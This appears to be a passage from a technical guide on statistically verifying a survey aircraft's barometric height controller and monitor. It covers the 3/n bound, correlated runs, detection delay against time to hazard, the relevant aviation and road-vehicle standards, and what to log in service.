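| Measure | How to record it | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height error | True height, averaged over one minute | Never below 51 m |
| Lowest height | True height at any moment | Never below 46 m |
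| Detection delay | Time from the start of the error to the alarm | Before 6 m of height is lost: 43 minutes at 1 hPa an hour, 14 minutes at 3 hPa an hour, 13 seconds for a jump of 8.3 m |
| Time to hazard | Time from the start of the error until the aircraft reaches the treetops | At least 90% of the calculated time: 130 minutes at 1 hPa an hour, 43 minutes at 3 hPa an hour |

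## Judging what the test results prove

The test plan lists 33 flights but not how many times to repeat each one. Gusts are random, so a controller that fails in one flight out of five would pass a single attempt 80% of the time. The number of repeats the engineers need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out.

### The 3/n rule

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

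p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A controller that fails more often than that would get through all 300 runs less than one time in 20.

Repeating each of the 33 flights 300 times makes 9,900 flights of up to three hours each, or at most about 30,000 hours. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would finish them in about 12 days. If no run fails, the 1% bound holds for all 33 flights at once, because any flight with a 1% failure rate would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in its 300 runs. Running each flight only once gives much weaker evidence. If all 33 succeed, that limits their average failure rate to about 9%, and a flight that fails half the time has an even chance of going unnoticed.

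One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Developers usually fix the fault and test again. The count then restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller. Rerunning only the flight that failed isn't enough, since the fix may have broken something else.

### When 300 runs count as ten

The rule assumes independent runs. If an operator makes 300 real flights, 30 on each of ten days, the flights on any one day share the same weather. With m flights a day and a correlation ρ between the results of flights on the same day, the effective number of runs is roughly

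n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within a day | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Engineers can't estimate ρ from failures if a test record has none, so they have to use a measurement that varies between flights, such as the lowest height in each flight. If it varies much more from day to day than within a day, ρ is high. In a simulator, 300 runs with the same random seed provide no more evidence than one run.

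### Conditions the tests left out

The bound holds only for the conditions that the runs sampled. Let q be the share of service flights in conditions outside the tests. Every one of those flights might fail, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − q)(3/n) + q

More test runs shrink the first term but don't change q. With the pressure falling by 1 hPa an hour, a survey aircraft with only a barometer could complete 300 flights of 20 minutes without failure and still hit the trees on every three-hour flight. If 5% of service flights were that long, the overall bound would be 6%, not 1%.

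The X-31's 300 flights with its unheated probe supported a failure rate below about 1% per flight by the 3/n rule, but only for flights in dry desert air.

### Comparing detection and response with time to hazard

A monitor can detect every error and a fallback can recover from every alarm, and the aircraft can still crash if the two together take too long. The system passes only if, at every drift rate in the test,

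detection delay + response time + margin < time to hazard

For the survey aircraft, the margin is the height set aside for recovery and gusts, which leaves 9 m of the original 20 m for sensor errors. Suppose the operator takes two minutes to confirm an alarm and start the fallback's climb. The alarm times in the table are for the cumulative-sum test without noise.

| Fall in pressure | Alarm after | Alarm plus response | Time to lose 9 m |
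|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hPa an hour | 155 minutes | 157 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 hPa an hour | 26 minutes | 28 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 3 hPa an hour | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 hPa an hour | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

The system fails when air pressure changes at 10 hPa an hour. In calm air the aircraft would take about 14 minutes to reach the trees, so a test that recorded only crashes would count this as a success.

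When the pressure changes at 10 hPa an hour instead of 1, the available time falls to a tenth, but the alarm delay falls only to about a fifth and the response time doesn't fall. The alarm delay and response time together fit within the available time only up to about 7 hPa an hour. An automatic response within ten seconds would reduce their total at 10 hPa an hour to 5.9 minutes, which is just short enough.

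Engineers should apply the rule to each run separately, because noise makes the detection delay vary. They must count a run with no alarm as a failure. Such a run has no delay to record, but if they leave it out of the average, a monitor that misses the hardest cases will look faster than one that detects them late.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

The system fails at one of the three fastest drift rates in the table, but averaging across the three hides the failure. On average, alarm plus response takes about 17 minutes and the aircraft takes about 31 minutes to lose 9 m, which looks like a comfortable margin.

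Averages can be just as misleading in comparisons of controllers. The invented figures below give the lowest clearance above the treetops in five tests, where the safety limit is 6 m.

| Test | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow ramp | 11 m | 13 m |
| Fast ramp | 9 m | 1 m |
| Jump | 10 m | 12 m |
| Intermittent error | 8 m | 11 m |
| Strong gusts | 12 m | 13 m |
| Average | 10 m | 10 m |

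Controller B does better in four of the five tests but breaks the limit in the other one. An extra 2 m of clearance in the slow ramp doesn't make up for nearly hitting the trees in the fast one. The average would be the right measure for something like battery use, where a good flight offsets a bad one.

The worst of 300 runs is usually worse than the worst of 30, so a controller can look less safe just because it was tested more. It is better to compare the number of failures in each condition with a maximum set beforehand, then use averages to choose among the controllers that pass. Aviation certification follows similar reasoning, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. High overall accuracy isn't enough, and engineers also have to establish a model's limits.

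### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard that comes closest to addressing hidden coupling. It covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is insufficient, even if nothing has broken, such as when a camera loses sight of a car in glare. It provides guidance on design, testing and monitoring in service, and a framework for arguing that no unreasonable risk remains. The developer still has to choose and defend the limits for a particular sensor.

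ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* excludes cyberattacks and faults covered by the ISO 26262 series from the scope of the coming second edition of ISO 21448. Whether the standard covers a wrong sensor reading can therefore depend on whether glare, a failed component or an attacker caused it. A company that divides its testing the same way may never test glare together with a failing camera. The new edition was still a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 edition is the one to use for now.

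ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including errors that come from the training data or the model. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation UL, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product has to address. It requires developers to track indicators that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once the product is in service, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

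### Standards for aircraft

DO-160, from the US standards body RTCA, and its European equivalent, ED-14, cover environmental tests of aircraft equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-14H* (2025) describes the tests as a way to determine in a laboratory how equipment performs in conditions representative of flight. They are a good source of data on how sensitive a barometer is to cold or damp air. But the survey aircraft's barometer could pass all of them, because the height error arises only when software converts pressure into height.

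The tests also don't measure service life, as EUROCAE's *Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment* points out. They may not cover the finished product either. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 135 Environmental Testing* (2025) questions whether a supplier of generic hardware can claim compliance if the customer later adds its own hardware configuration and software.

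A reviewer should ask which version of DO-160 a sensor passed, because the FAA's existing circular, *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011), accepts versions going back to 1997. RTCA's *DO-160() Standards & Training* lists version G, from 2010, as the current one. RTCA's target dates for version H have included March and September 2026. The agenda for a meeting due to start on 31 August, RTCA's *Ninety-Eighth Meeting Special Committee 135* (2026), still listed comments on four sections, followed by a motion to publish. The FAA plans to adopt version H through a new circular, according to RTCA's *December 2025 PMC Report* (2025).

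Aviation's main standard for learned controllers isn't finished. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International has been working on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, which suggests the committee doesn't expect the standard to fully cover controllers trained this way.

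EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that by September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to the public comments and that a second proposal, for particular fields of aviation, was still to come. A survey aircraft that flies without human supervision would be at Level 3 on EASA's scale, defined as automated operation with limited or no real-time human intervention. EASA added Level 3 and reinforcement learning to its guidance only in June 2026. Until these documents are final, the developer of such an aircraft has to justify most of the evidence case by case.

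### What to log in service

Service flights include conditions that the testers didn't choose. To learn from them, an operator has to record more than crashes and alarms. The survey aircraft's log should contain:

- The raw pressure as well as the height calculated from it, with the satellite and rangefinder heights and the controller's commands.
- The monitor's scores, even when they are below the alarm limit.
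- Temperature, airspeed, supply voltage, location and the time since zeroing.
- Software versions, repairs, calibrations, and anything the crew did to get rid of a warning.

Hodge and colleagues add that a system should log any violation that would invalidate its safety case. If the survey aircraft's safety case assumes that pressure never falls by more than 3 hPa in a flight, a fall of 4 hPa makes that assumption false, even if the flight ends safely.

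Every landing at the take-off point also reveals the barometer's error, because the reading there should be zero. A second barometer left on the ground shows how much of that error came from the weather. The operator subtracts this and the other effects on the list, such as sensor temperature, which can account for up to 1.7 m. If an error of 3 m remains on several flights, all of them after rain, the list is probably missing something, perhaps water in the pressure opening. This check can't reveal errors that exist only in flight, such as those from airspeed or the propellers, so for those the operator has to use the difference between the barometer's height and the satellite height.

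The pattern of unexplained residuals can narrow down the cause. A residual in only one aircraft suggests a problem with that unit, a residual in every aircraft at a single site suggests a cause at that site, and a residual that appears everywhere after an update suggests a cause in the software. If an engineer compares the residuals with 40 logged variables at the usual 5% significance level, about two will seem related by chance. The engineer therefore needs to confirm a suspected coupling on new flights or in a test chamber.

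The total number of alarms is also useful. If the monitor gives one false alarm every 16 hours on flights where the barometer is known to be right, 100 three-hour flights should produce about 19. A count of 35 would be nearly four standard deviations above that, even if each alarm looked harmless when it happened.

An operator should reopen the list of environmental variables when:

- A residual keeps coming back and no entry on the list explains it.
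- A logged variable leaves the range that the tests covered.
- Somebody changes the hardware near a sensor, the software, the site or the way the crew calibrates.
- The crew finds a routine workaround for a recurring warning, as the technicians on Guam did.
- Another operator reports an accident with a similar sensor.

Standards bodies revise their lists for the same reasons. RTCA's committee is considering tests for volcanic ash and looking into carbon dust, which conducts electricity and is now widespread in the aircraft industry.

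### Can anyone bound the hazards that nobody listed?

Engineers disagree about whether tests before deployment can bound the risk from hazards missing from the list. Those who think they can argue that if the test flights are a random sample of the flights the aircraft will make in service, unlisted variables will vary during the tests as they will in service, so the 3/n bound includes their effects.

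Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of seeing a kind of problem that has not occurred yet. For the next flight, that chance is roughly the number of kinds of problem seen exactly once, divided by the number of flights so far. If four kinds of problem each occurred exactly once in 1,000 flights, the estimate is 0.4%.

A fallback that uses the rangefinder also protects the aircraft when the barometer reads too high for a reason nobody listed, such as an insect in the pressure opening.

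The first objection to relying on test results is that test flights sample past conditions, and the surroundings change. Hodge and colleagues note that developers may not fully know the environment at design time, while traditional safety assurance requires most safety knowledge in advance.

Flight testing is also a slow way to show that failures are rare. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 flights takes 300,000 flights without a failure, or 900,000 hours at three hours each. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying eight hours a day would need about three years, and any important software change would mean starting again. The fallback does not remove the problem entirely, because it works only if no unlisted cause affects the barometer and the rangefinder together.

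The sampling argument seems right for failure rates of around 1% in surroundings that stay much the same, but it doesn't cover rates of one in 100,000 or changes that come after the tests. In those cases, the claim of safety has to rest partly on physical reasoning about what two sensors could share, and testing can only partly support that reasoning.

The survey operator can still choose early flights that give more evidence at little risk. Full three-hour flights at 100 m would clear the treetops by 60 m, so a barometer error of 25 m would leave 35 m of clearance. The operator could see from the log how the error grows. First flights of 20 minutes at 60 m would reveal almost nothing about the effect of pressure, though they might seem more cautious.
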